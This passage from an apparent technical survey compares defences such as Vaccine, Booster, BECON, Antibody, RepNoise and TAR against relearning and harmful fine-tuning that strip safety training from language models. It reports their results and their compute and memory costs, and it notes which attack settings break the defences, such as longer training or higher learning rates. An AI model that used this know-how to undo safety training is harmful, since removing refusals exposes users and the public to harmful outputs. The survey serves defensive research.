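| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, relearning undid 93% of EFUF's improvement and about 1% of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, it undid 60% of EFUF's and 26% of SARE's. SAM therefore helped both models, but it helped LLaVA much more, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

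Human raters found invented objects in 42% of LLaVA's descriptions before unlearning. EFUF reduced this to 24%, and relearning raised it to only 29%. SARE stayed at 21%. SAM still did better, but by this measure ordinary unlearning kept most of its benefit, whereas the automatic check suggested it had lost nearly all of it.

These percentages cannot be compared with UE, because inventing an object is a mistake about a picture, while answering a biology question means recalling something learned. The LoRA results still matter for other kinds of unlearning. For both SARE models, training on 10,000 ordinary examples brought back more invented objects than the attack with 140 chosen examples, so a customer who does not intend to undo the unlearning could do more damage than a small deliberate attack.

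## Do these techniques keep safety training in place under harmful fine-tuning?

These techniques largely keep safety training in place in a fine-tuning service, where the provider sets the learning rate and the number of epochs. Booster and BECON, which both flatten the loss on harmful answers, cut the harmful score by more than half in most tests where a fifth of a customer's data was harmful. They gave published weights little protection once the attacker trained for longer or raised the learning rate. Most of these results come from researchers comparing their own defence with others.

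### Shifting hidden states instead of weights

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) introduced *Vaccine*, the first perturbation-based defence of this kind. To find out what harmful fine-tuning changes inside a model, they ran the safety-training examples through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers moved. When more of the customer's data was harmful, the outputs moved further and the model's loss on safe answers rose. They concluded that this movement, which they call "harmful embedding drift", breaks the refusals, but this correlation is weak evidence of causation.

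A layer that turns an input x into Wx will, after fine-tuning adds W̃ to its weights, produce Wx + W̃x. Vaccine imitates the extra term by shifting the layer's output directly during safety training:

minimise over θ: max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_align(θ, ε)

Here ε collects the shifts ε₁ to ε_L, one for each layer's output, and ℓ_align is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. To first order, the worst shift for layer l is

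ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The limit ρ applies to all the layers together. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ were 1, the shifts would have lengths 0.6 and 0.8. As in SAM, one forward and backward pass finds the shifts, and a second computes the training gradient with the shifts in place.

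Vaccine smooths the loss on safe answers, so the developer needs no examples of harmful answers. However, its objective does not directly reduce the gradient on harmful answers. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, Vaccine lowered the harmful score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary safety training, and lowered accuracy on the customer's task by at most 1.8%.

### Harmful examples in a customer's data

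Nguyen and colleagues compared Vaccine with three other defences while testing their own method, BECON. In the main experiment, a customer uploads 1,000 examples to a service that fine-tunes Llama-2-7B: 800 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 200 harmful requests with harmful answers. The provider trains for 20 epochs with LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The harmful score comes from 699 malicious questions, and each result is an average over three random seeds.

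Vaccine, Booster and BECON modify safety training. Lisa modifies the customer's fine-tuning by alternating between safety data and the customer's data and penalising large changes to the weights. The last column of the table covers nine combinations of three models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B) and three tasks (mathematics, judging whether a film review is positive, and sorting news articles by subject).

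| Defence | Harmful score, Llama-2-7B on mathematics | Mathematics accuracy (%) | Range of harmful scores over nine combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.94 | 10.90 | 14.5 to 40.8 |
| Vaccine | 23.60 | 11.70 | 18.2 to 51.7 |
| Booster | 9.06 | 16.27 | 2.2 to 28.5 |
| Lisa | 5.86 | 9.23 | 3.9 to 34.7 |
| BECON | 3.72 | 15.43 | 2.5 to 16.2 |

BECON had the lowest harmful score in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, Qwen on mathematics, Booster scored 2.19 and BECON 2.48, a difference of about two answers out of 699. On Gemma with news articles, BECON did much better than Booster, scoring 4.24 against 19.22. Protection also varied a lot between tasks. BECON's score on Llama was 3.72 with mathematics data but 13.59 with news articles, even though the proportion of harmful examples was the same.

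Vaccine gave no consistent benefit here. Its harmful score was higher than that of ordinary safety training in six of the nine combinations, and on Gemma it was 6 to 12 points higher. Poor settings may be one reason. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both Vaccine and Booster can fail unless their perturbation size is carefully tuned. The data may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues built separate sets of harmful examples for safety training, attack and scoring because the sets in earlier work overlapped.

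T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, saves memory by shifting the outputs of only the layers that seem most important for safety. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing defences, includes its own version of T-Vaccine and reports reproducing a result from the original paper. With a tenth of the data harmful, the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness rate of 7% and a task accuracy of 91.2%. This supports T-Vaccine in only one setting and does not settle how Vaccine itself compares with Booster or BECON.

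*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) found mixed results from combining Vaccine and Booster. All the models refused every harmful prompt before the attack. Afterwards, the refusal rate was 50% with Booster, 30% with Vaccine and 20% with both. But the combined defence had the best score from OpenAI's moderation system, at 0.315 (lower is better), compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. The choice of measure can change which defence looks best, because a model can answer a harmful prompt without producing much harmful material.

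### More harmful data, and different harmful data

In the mathematics experiment, harmful scores rose as the share of harmful examples increased, but much more slowly under the better defences. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B.

| Defence | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.05 | 10.68 | 19.06 | 27.85 |
| Vaccine | 1.29 | 7.15 | 19.55 | 29.33 |
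| Booster | 1.38 | 1.76 | 5.10 | 13.49 |
| Lisa | 0.95 | 3.05 | 4.62 | 8.16 |
| BECON | 1.86 | 2.00 | 3.62 | 7.06 |

When 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster and BECON worked almost equally well, and Vaccine also helped a little. BECON did better than Booster only when more of the data was harmful. At 25%, its harmfulness score was about half of Booster's but only about one point lower than Lisa's. Fine-tuning on mathematics data without harmful examples did almost no damage to safety, even in the ordinary model.

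These attacks used harmful examples from BeaverTails, and the safety training used different examples from the same collection. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the service test with harmful examples from another collection, PureBad-100, making up a tenth of the data. BECON scored between 2.5 and 3.0 on the three tasks, against 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary safety training. This is encouraging, but they ran the test only on Llama-2-7B and did not include the other defences.

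On the newer Qwen3-4B, BECON scored 1.3 to 4.8 and Booster 2.1 to 6.9, while ordinary safety training scored 7.8 to 17.5. BECON also beat Booster on two other newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, though sometimes only slightly. Flattening the harmful loss therefore helps on models other than Llama-2, at least up to nine billion weights.

### Giving harmful examples less weight

A provider can add a second safeguard while training on the customer's data. *Antibody* combines a flatter harmful loss with a rule that gives suspicious examples less influence. For each request x and answer y in the customer's data, the program computes the score

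r = log [ π(y | x) / π(refusal | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the customer's answer and π(refusal | x) is the probability that it gives to a standard refusal. A safety-trained model should prefer the refusal when the request is harmful, which makes r low. Within each batch, the example's weight is proportional to exp(r/τ), and τ is 1 in the experiments.

For example, suppose a batch has 13 harmless examples with r = 2 and three harmful ones with r = −3. The harmful examples would make up 3/16, or about 19%, of the total weight in ordinary training, but they make up about 0.15% with this rule. The provider does not have to label any examples, because the rule uses the model's own refusals as its signal.

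The signal fails if the model starts to lose its refusals during fine-tuning, because harmful examples then gain weight and refusals weaken faster. To prevent this, the developer adds another term during safety training. The program simulates a training step on harmful data, then trains the shifted model to give standard refusals to the same requests. This is meant to help the model still recognise harmful examples after its refusals have weakened slightly.

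The results for Llama-2-7B, again with a fifth of the data harmful, were very good on three tasks and much worse on the fourth.

| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training | Booster | Lisa | *Antibody* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 36.29 | 14.31 | 22.94 | 1.48 |
| News articles | 34.57 | 15.88 | 20.93 | 1.24 |
| Mathematics | 23.94 | 9.06 | 5.86 | 1.24 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 39.48 | 36.91 | 11.44 | 24.18 |

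General instructions may be harder because they look more like the harmful requests than film reviews do, but the longer training, 100 epochs instead of 20, may also contribute. General instructions are the closest task to what a customer building a chatbot would upload, and Lisa protected the model better on them. This result comes from one seed, while the others are averages over three.

Most of *Antibody*'s advantage comes from parts of the method other than flattening the harmful loss. On the mathematics task, flattening reduced the score from 23.94 to 13.02. Adding the example weights reduced it to 4.44, and adding the refusal term brought it to 1.24. Mathematics accuracy was 15.07% with the full method, compared with 10.90% after ordinary safety training and 16.27% with Booster.

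A provider can combine two existing defences, Booster during safety training and Lisa during fine-tuning, to get protection similar to that of *Antibody*, which was designed to cover both stages. Averaged over the film, news and mathematics tasks, the harmful score was 1.84 with this combination and 1.32 with *Antibody* on Llama, and 1.67 and 0.72 on Qwen. On Gemma the combination did better, with 2.72 against 4.71 for *Antibody*.

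Booster needs a lot of safety data. With 1,000 safety-training examples instead of the usual 4,972, its average harmful score over the three tasks rose from 13.08 to 39.34, while *Antibody*'s rose from 1.32 to 6.39. A developer with few examples of harmful requests and answers therefore cannot count on the protection that Booster gave in the main comparison.

*Antibody* and the BECON study share three authors and report identical results for ordinary safety training, Vaccine, Lisa and Booster wherever they include the same test. The two papers therefore provide only one independent set of measurements of the older defences.

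### When the attacker has the weights

An attacker who has a model's published weights can fine-tune it without Lisa or *Antibody*'s example weighting, and has no reason to mix mathematics problems into the harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA on only harmful examples.

They also included two defences designed for published weights. TAR simulates a multi-step fine-tuning attack during safety training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model remains safe. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, leaving less useful information for an attacker to recover.

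| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.63 | 50.64 | 54.51 | 55.08 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 13.02 | 16.31 | 15.74 | 43.35 | 55.79 |
| Vaccine | 1.57 | 8.30 | 30.04 | 55.08 | 59.37 |
| Booster | 1.43 | 2.58 | 24.32 | 48.78 | 51.93 |
| BECON | 1.00 | 3.43 | 27.47 | 50.21 | 52.50 |

Vaccine, Booster and BECON all held up for five epochs of harmful fine-tuning, but had partly failed by 20 and mostly failed by 50. After 100 epochs, the model gave harmful answers to more than half the malicious questions, whichever defence was used.

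The low scores after five epochs are hard to interpret because the comparison did not include a model with ordinary safety training. In the service test, Vaccine was at best slightly better than ordinary safety training and often worse, yet it scored only 1.57 here. A model with ordinary safety training might therefore also have scored low after such a short attack. The results allow the defences to be compared with one another, but they don't measure how much any of them delayed the attacker.

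Raising the learning rate broke the defences without any more training steps. The results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ are identical to those for five epochs, so the learning-rate sweep evidently used five epochs throughout.

| Defence | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 28.47 | 42.63 | 56.08 | 55.79 | 54.94 |
| RepNoise | 10.16 | 13.02 | 9.63 | 54.51 | 56.08 |
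| Vaccine | 0.86 | 1.57 | 35.62 | 54.36 | 57.80 |
| Booster | 1.00 | 1.43 | 34.48 | 49.07 | 56.22 |
| BECON | 1.14 | 1.00 | 34.33 | 47.93 | 54.51 |

For Vaccine, Booster and BECON, five epochs at ten times the learning rate did about as much damage as 50 epochs at the original rate. BECON scored 47.93 in one case and 50.21 in the other. A defence that makes an attack take ten times as many steps offers much less protection if a higher learning rate cancels the increase.

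BECON's lead over Booster also disappeared in this setting. Booster had the lower score in five of the six tests that varied training length, including one at 75 epochs, while BECON had the lower score in five of the six that varied learning rate. In the training-length tests, the two methods' scores differed by at most 3.15 points. All these tests used a single seed, so they give no good reason to prefer either method for published weights.

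RepNoise's results vary so much between random seeds that a single run can be misleading. At 20 epochs, it appeared to beat BECON clearly, scoring 15.74 against 27.47 (lower is better), so Nguyen and colleagues repeated both runs with two more seeds. RepNoise then scored 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON scored 24.61 and 24.57. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, RepNoise's three scores were 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. On average, BECON was ahead in the first test and the two were about level in the second. A developer using RepNoise would have to test the exact model they plan to release, because another run could be far weaker.

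TAR's results are also hard to interpret. It scored 28.47 even under the gentlest attack, which is surprising for a method that simulates attacks during training. The comparison omits its score before the attack, so the model may already have been unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues also chose TAR's settings themselves, and its designers might have got better results.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker who updates all the weights instead of using LoRA. BECON's score stayed between 0.72 and 4.86 at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. In a separate test, it rose from 0.86 after one epoch to 5.87 after five, and was still rising when the test ended. They concluded that the model remains robust, but the attack used only 100 harmful examples. With the usual batch size of 16, five epochs would be about 35 updates. They didn't run the attack on another defence or an ordinary model for comparison,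 and the learning rates were lower than those that had broken BECON under LoRA.

### What the protection costs the model

To check for damage to general ability, Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with a Llama-2-7B that had not been through their procedure. The first four tests below measure the model as released, and the last three measure its accuracy after fine-tuning on a harmless task.

| Test | Without BECON (%) | With BECON (%) |
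|---|---|---|
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 45.66 | 45.14 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 38.94 | 42.54 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 76.30 | 71.74 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 58.96 | 55.26 |
| Film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.90 | 93.50 |
| News articles, after fine-tuning | 84.10 | 88.47 |
| Mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.17 | 15.97 |

Accuracy fell by about four points in school science and sentence continuation, which MMLU alone would not have shown. But BECON may not have caused all of the loss. In the service experiment, the ordinary safety-trained model reached 12.23% on mathematics after training on clean data. The comparison model reached 18.17%, which suggests it had no safety training. If so, ordinary safety training lowered later mathematics accuracy by about six points, and BECON lowered it by about two.

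This would also explain why Booster and BECON seemed to improve mathematics in the service test. They may have harmed the model's ability to learn less than ordinary safety training did. Lisa reduced mathematics accuracy further, probably because it keeps pulling the model back towards its safety data. The choice of defence made little difference on the customer's other tasks. Accuracy stayed between 91.7% and 94.8% on film reviews and between 82.4% and 86.8% on news articles for every method and model.

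### Smoothing during harmless fine-tuning

A provider can also apply perturbation methods during a customer's training to limit how much harmless data weakens refusals. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) shift a model's hidden states while it learns the customer's task. They choose the shift by comparing the gradients for safe and harmful answers to the same requests. Averaged over three models, the harmful score was 32.5 before fine-tuning, 37.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1 with their method.

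The method's advantage was smaller when the customer's data contained harmful examples. When a quarter of the data was harmful, Llama-2 scored 29.1 with this method and 32.2 to 39.4 with the other defences tested (lower is safer). Llama-2 scored 30.9 before the attack, so the method prevented further damage, but the model was still far from safe by this measure.

ASAM, the adaptive version of SAM, has had a more independent test, by researchers who invented neither it nor LoRA, which they also tested. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used ASAM to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They tested three versions of each model: the public release, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. They then used GPT-4o mini to count unsafe answers to harmful prompts.

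The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after training on 100 examples and then on 5,000. Before fine-tuning, the public versions gave unsafe answers to 6% or 7% of the prompts, and the versions with extra safety training gave none.

| Starting model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ASAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, public release | 75.4 / 71.2 | 63.3 / 68.5 | 2.4 / 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 / 74.8 | 77.6 / 67.3 | 24.5 / 58.8 |
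| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 / 67.6 | 42.1 / 49.4 | 11.0 / 31.2 |
| Qwen, public release | 63.6 / 57.9 | 32.7 / 60.3 | 4.5 / 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 / 69.4 | 18.7 / 52.1 | 0.1 / 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 / 57.6 | 24.5 / 34.2 | 2.5 / 16.7 |

When Qwen was fine-tuned on 100 examples, ASAM reduced the damage by 31 to 54 percentage points. With 5,000 examples, the reduction was only 17 and 23 points for the versions with extra safety training, and there was none for the public release. On Llama, ASAM helped only modestly with either number of examples. LoRA did better than ASAM in every case.

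ASAM may do little here because it smooths the loss on the customer's instructions, whereas Booster and BECON act on the loss for harmful answers.

The training settings were also harsh. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced the public Llama's MMLU accuracy from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so a provider would not want to sell the model even if it were safe. Accuracy was higher with ASAM (35.9%) and LoRA (65.3%), so neither protected safety at the expense of general ability. Kim and colleagues' earlier experiments suggest that gentler settings would have prevented some of the safety loss too.

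A small amount of safety training also repaired the damage. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair mostly preserved general ability, although one Llama model lost about 11 points on a reading test. A fine-tuning provider could therefore add a short round of safety training before giving the customer access to the model. The experiments do not show whether so few examples would repair a model trained on harmful answers.

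## How much computation and memory does each technique add in principle?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) doubles the computation of ordinary training but multiplies that of unlearning by only about 1.5. Randomised smoothing and the gradient and curvature penalties take between 1.5 and 3.5 times as much computation as plain unlearning, depending on the implementation. Weight averaging adds almost no computation. For a model with seven billion weights, most of the techniques also need at least 14 GB of extra memory.

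Fan and colleagues report neither running times nor memory use, so these figures come from counting the operations in their formulas. The figures are for an efficient implementation, and real training code may do more work.

### Counting gradients

The unit of computation is the gradient evaluation, one forward and one backward pass over a batch. Ordinary training needs one per step, and SAM needs a second at the shifted weights, so people usually say it doubles the computation.

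Plain unlearning needs two gradient evaluations per step, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. SAM evaluates the forget gradient twice, at θ and at θ + δ, and the retain gradient once, at θ, so each step needs three evaluations. A run of 125 steps therefore takes 375 evaluations instead of 250.

The saving depends on keeping the retain loss out of the perturbation. Tang and Khanna's version computes both gradients at both points, so it needs four evaluations and twice the computation of plain unlearning. The ratio of 1.5 also assumes that the forget and retain batches are the same size. If the retain batch were twice as large, SAM would need a third more computation than plain unlearning.

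Almost all the computation in a gradient evaluation is matrix multiplication. For a fully connected network with L layers, Karakida and colleagues count about 3L matrix products. The forward pass takes L, propagating the error signals back through the layers takes another L, and computing the weight gradients from those signals takes the last L. A forward pass therefore takes about a third as much computation as a gradient evaluation.

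NPO needs one such forward pass through the original model, because its loss compares a text's current probability with its probability under that model. The original model never changes, so the developer can compute these probabilities once and save them. Without saved probabilities, a plain NPO step takes about 2.33 evaluations and a SAM step 3.33, which lowers the ratio of SAM to plain NPO computation to 1.43.

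Randomised smoothing with three samples needs three forget gradients at randomly shifted weights and one retain gradient, which is twice as many gradient evaluations as plain unlearning. It doesn't use the forget gradient at θ, so with a single sample it would need no more evaluations than plain unlearning, but the estimate would be noisier.

A gradient penalty computed by finite differences compares the forget gradients at θ and θ + rv. With the retain gradient, it needs three gradient evaluations, the same as SAM. A central difference, which steps forwards and backwards from θ, is more precise but needs a fourth. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) found little benefit from the extra precision in image classifiers, which reached 94.8% accuracy with central differences and 94.7% with forward ones.

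### Why curvature regularisation needs five

The penalty in curvature regularisation already contains two gradients, and training has to differentiate the length of their difference. Let g₀ be the forget gradient at θ and g₁ the forget gradient at θ + μv, so the penalty is γ‖g₁ − g₀‖. Let u be g₁ − g₀ scaled to length one. If the program treats v as a constant, the gradient of the penalty is

γ [H(θ + μv)u − H(θ)u]

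where H(θ + μv) is the Hessian at the shifted weights. The program can estimate each product by taking another short step, this time of length r along u:

H(θ + μv)u ≈ [∇ℓ_f(θ + μv + ru) − g₁] / r

H(θ)u ≈ [∇ℓ_f(θ + ru) − g₀] / r

This requires forget gradients at θ, θ + μv, θ + μv + ru and θ + ru. The retain gradient brings the total to five, 2.5 times as many as plain unlearning requires.

Programmers call treating v as a constant "detaching" it. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used the same trick to penalise gradients with respect to a classifier's input, replacing double backpropagation with two ordinary passes. Detaching v is harmless to first order for the gradient penalty on weights, but it changes what the penalty does in curvature regularisation.

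For example, the Hessian of the valley ½(100x² + y²) is the same everywhere, so the two products cancel and the penalty has no effect on training. Detaching v therefore stops training from lowering the penalty just by turning the gradient away from a steep direction. The remaining part moves the weights towards places with less curvature along v.

The total is five gradient evaluations whether or not v is detached. Letting v vary adds another product with H(θ), but the program can add the two vectors first and multiply their sum by H(θ) once.

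### Averaging, and defences for safety training

Weight averaging needs no extra gradients. Fan and colleagues start averaging at step 100 of 125 and repeat it every five steps, so the average contains at most six sets of weights. The first set only starts the average, and adding each of the other five takes one multiplication, one addition and one division per weight, for a total of at most 15 operations per weight over the whole run.

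A gradient evaluation takes about six operations per weight for every token, because each weight is used in three matrix products, with one multiplication and one addition in each. With 1,000 tokens in a batch, the run's 250 gradient evaluations take about 1.5 million operations per weight, 100,000 times as many as the averaging. Averaging checkpoints from a SAM run takes the same amount of computation, but SAM adds its own during training. Running the averaged model takes no extra computation or memory because, as Song and Zheng point out, merging produces a single model of the original size.

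Ordinary safety training, the baseline for defences against harmful fine-tuning, uses one gradient per step. Vaccine uses two, which doubles the computation. Booster triples it, using one gradient on safe answers and two on harmful ones, one before and one after its simulated attack step. SAM also uses three gradients per step, but its increase is only 1.5-fold because its baseline already uses two.

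### The cost of exact derivatives

Double backpropagation, the exact method, amounts to ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep (*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, 2019).

Karakida and colleagues count 3L matrix products to compute the gradient and another 6L to differentiate the penalty, because backpropagating through each product takes two more. The total of 9L is equivalent to three gradient evaluations. The retain gradient adds a fourth, so an exact gradient penalty takes twice as much computation as plain unlearning, compared with 1.5 times for finite differences.

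Exact curvature regularisation has to differentiate through the gradients at both θ and θ + μv. By the same count, this takes 18L products, or six gradient evaluations. The retain gradient brings the total to seven, 3.5 times the computation of plain unlearning.

Exact derivatives pose a further difficulty in language models, whose attention layers usually run on fast routines such as FlashAttention or the one built into PyTorch. *GradMem* (2026), which trains language models by differentiating through gradient steps, found that these routines do not support the second differentiation. It needed a custom version, which was faster and used less memory than a simple implementation. Finite differences work with the standard routines.

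### What has to stay in memory

OPTML-Group's *GradDiff-Unlearned w/ SAM Model on Task "WMDP"*, one of the models Fan and colleagues published, has seven billion parameters. It loads in bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number, so one copy of the weights takes 14 GB. The gradient has one entry per weight and takes another 14 GB. AdamW also keeps two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 56 GB if everything uses two bytes. Each further copy of the weights adds 14 GB, a quarter of that total. NPO may also need 14 GB for the original model, unless the developer has saved its probabilities.

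SAM has to return to θ after computing a gradient at θ + δ, so the program must save either the original weights or the first gradient, g, each of which takes 14 GB. Saving g is enough because δ is g multiplied by a single number. In the SAM code of Towhee, an open-source machine-learning library, that number is ρ / (‖g‖ + 10⁻¹²), where the constant prevents division by zero. The program can't recompute g instead of saving a copy, because it would have to be back at θ to do so.

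Randomised smoothing can undo its shifts without a copy of the weights if the program saves the seed, a number that makes the random generator repeat the same sequence. The program adds the noise, computes the gradient, then regenerates the noise and subtracts it. The three gradients can accumulate in the 14 GB that training already uses. Adding and subtracting the noise leaves small rounding errors, which restoring the weights from a saved copy would avoid.

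A finite-difference gradient penalty must keep the first gradient, g₀, to combine it with the second, g₁. It can also use g₀ to undo the shift in the weights, so it adds 14 GB of memory, like SAM. Curvature regularisation adds 28 GB because it needs both g₀ and g₁ − g₀ to find its directions.

Weight averaging needs 14 GB of memory for the average, and only once averaging starts. The developer could instead save the six checkpoints to disk, which takes 84 GB, and average them after training.

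Double backpropagation mainly increases the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results that a backward pass uses. According to Karakida and colleagues, it has to retain the activations, the backward error signals and the weight gradients. The error signals take roughly as much space as the activations, so a batch with 10 GB of activations would need about 20 GB for the two together, plus 14 GB for the weight gradients. Activation memory grows with the length and number of texts in the batch, whereas a copy of the weights takes a fixed amount.

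Exact curvature regularisation must store these numbers for two points at once, along with the shifted weights. This takes about 42 GB for arrays the size of the model's weights, plus three extra sets of activations.

Forward-mode differentiation can calculate an exact Hessian-vector product with less memory by tracking how each intermediate result changes as the weights move in a chosen direction. Applying it to the gradient calculation requires storing only the ordinary activations, according to a guide on ICLR Blogposts. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) explains that forward mode is usually impractical with many parameters because the computation grows with their number. This drawback doesn't apply to a gradient penalty, which needs the derivative in only one direction, v.

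In the guide's benchmarks, a Hessian-vector product generally took two to three times as much memory as a gradient. The choice of method mattered less than the theory predicts, and when the JAX software compiled the whole calculation in advance, all the methods used about the same memory.

### When two bytes are too few

The 14 GB figure may be too low, because two-byte numbers are too coarse for some of these calculations. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A SAM shift with ρ = 0.01, spread evenly across the weights, changes each one by only about 0.0000001, so adding it to a weight of 0.01 leaves that weight unchanged.

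Some of the shift would survive rounding, because real gradients are uneven and the values a two-byte weight can take are closer together near zero. Applying the full shift requires four-byte weights in the forward pass as well as in storage, and each copy then takes 28 GB. Many training programs already keep a four-byte master copy of the weights so that small updates do not disappear. SAM can restore the original weights from that copy without saving another, but the shift still disappears if the program rounds the weights to two bytes before the forward pass.

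Bfloat16's coarse precision also worsens the rounding error in finite differences. With a step of 0.01 and a gradient penalty of strength 1, the bottom of Fan and colleagues' search range, the update is 100 times the second gradient minus 99 times the first. Rounding a number to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%, so rounding the second gradient alone could cause an error in the update of about 40% of the original gradient entry.

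An exponential moving average of the weights can stop changing if it is stored in bfloat16, because rounding erases small updates. Suppose the newest weights get a share of 0.001 and one weight is 1% larger than its average. The next update should raise the average by 0.001%, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least 0.4%, so the result rounds back to the old value. A provider should therefore store the average in four bytes per weight, which takes 28 GB for a model with 7 billion weights.

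### Ways to reduce the memory

The program needs to save a copy of only the weights it shifts. For Fan and colleagues' seven-layer shift with RMU, that copy would take about 3 GB.

LoRA reduces the memory much further. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter adds two thin matrices with only 65,536 entries in total, or 1/256 as many. At that ratio, the extra copy shrinks from 14 GB to about 55 MB. Gradient evaluations also take less computation, because the program can skip most of the weight gradients, but the ratios between the techniques stay roughly the same.

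With LoRA, SAM searches only the changes that the adapter can make, but an attacker who has the published model can train all its weights. The developer could train through LoRA and still shift all the weights during SAM's search, but would then need the full gradient and a full copy of the weights again.

To average models fine-tuned with LoRA, a program has to multiply each checkpoint's two thin matrices before averaging, because their product is the change to the model. Averaging each matrix separately generally gives a different result. For example, if each matrix is a single number, and both are 1 at the first checkpoint and 3 at the second, the products are 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging the matrices first gives 2 and 2, whose product is 4.

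Sharding divides the weights among several processors. With eight GPUs, an extra copy takes 1.75 GB on each, rather than the 14 GB each would need for a full copy. The sharded copy still takes 14 GB in total, and the GPUs have to exchange weights for every additional pass. With SAM, the GPUs also have to add up their parts of the gradient's squared length before any of them can calculate its share of the shift.

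Moving the extra copy to the CPU's main memory frees the GPU memory it would occupy. This suits Fan and colleagues' weight averaging, which would transfer six sets of weights, or 84 GB, over the whole run. An exponential moving average updated at each of 1,000 steps would transfer 14,000 GB. SAM would have to move its copy out and back at every step, which comes to 3,500 GB in only 125 steps.

### Settings and total costs

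Extra settings add to the computation because the developer has to try several values, then attack each resulting model to test its resistance. Trying three values of ρ for SAM takes three unlearning runs, which together use 4.5 times the computation of one plain run. Curvature regularisation with finite differences has three settings, and trying three values of each in every combination would take 27 runs and 67.5 times the computation of one plain run. For weight averaging, the developer can save the checkpoints from a single run and try different starting points and intervals without training again.

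The table compares each technique with plain unlearning, which needs two gradient evaluations per step. The memory figures are for a model with seven billion weights, using two bytes per number and no LoRA or sharding.

| Technique | Extra gradient evaluations per step | Total computation | Extra memory | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 1 | 1.5 times | 14 GB | Radius ρ |
| Randomised smoothing, three samples | 2 | 2 times | Almost none with a saved seed, otherwise 14 GB | Noise size σ, number of samples |
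| Gradient penalty, finite difference | 1 | 1.5 times | 14 GB | Strength, step length r |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | Equivalent to 2 | 2 times | 14 GB and one more set of activations | Strength |
| Curvature regularisation, finite differences | 3 | 2.5 times | 28 GB | Strength γ, step lengths μ and r |
| Curvature regularisation, double backpropagation | Equivalent to 5 | 3.5 times | 42 GB and three more sets of activations | Strength γ, step length μ |
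| Weight averaging | 0 | Almost unchanged | 14 GB, or none on the GPU | Starting step, interval |

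## What overheads have been measured, and how can they be cut?

Vaccine, Booster and *Antibody*, which all smooth the model during safety training, took two to six times as long as ordinary safety training and needed up to a fifth more memory. The developer runs this training once per model, however many customers fine-tune it later. Finding good settings can take far more computation than the defence adds to a single run.

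These measurements all come from defences against harmful fine-tuning. For the techniques that Fan and colleagues compared in unlearning, a developer still has to rely on the gradient counts to estimate their overhead.

### Compared with ordinary safety training

Every test in the table used LoRA on Llama-2-7B. The last two columns show the defence's time and peak memory as multiples of those for ordinary safety training in the same test.

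| Defence | Measured in | Batch size | LoRA rank | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | *Vaccine* | 5 | 8 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
| Vaccine | *Booster* | 10 | 32 | 1.96 | 1.02 |
| Vaccine | *Antibody* | 16 | 32 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| Booster | *Booster* | 10 | 32 | 3.44 | 1.17 |
| Booster | *Antibody* | 16 | 32 | 5.09 | 1.20 |
| *Antibody* | *Antibody* | 16 | 32 | 5.81 | 1.20 |
| RepNoise | *Booster* | 10 | 32 | 4.98 | 1.47 |

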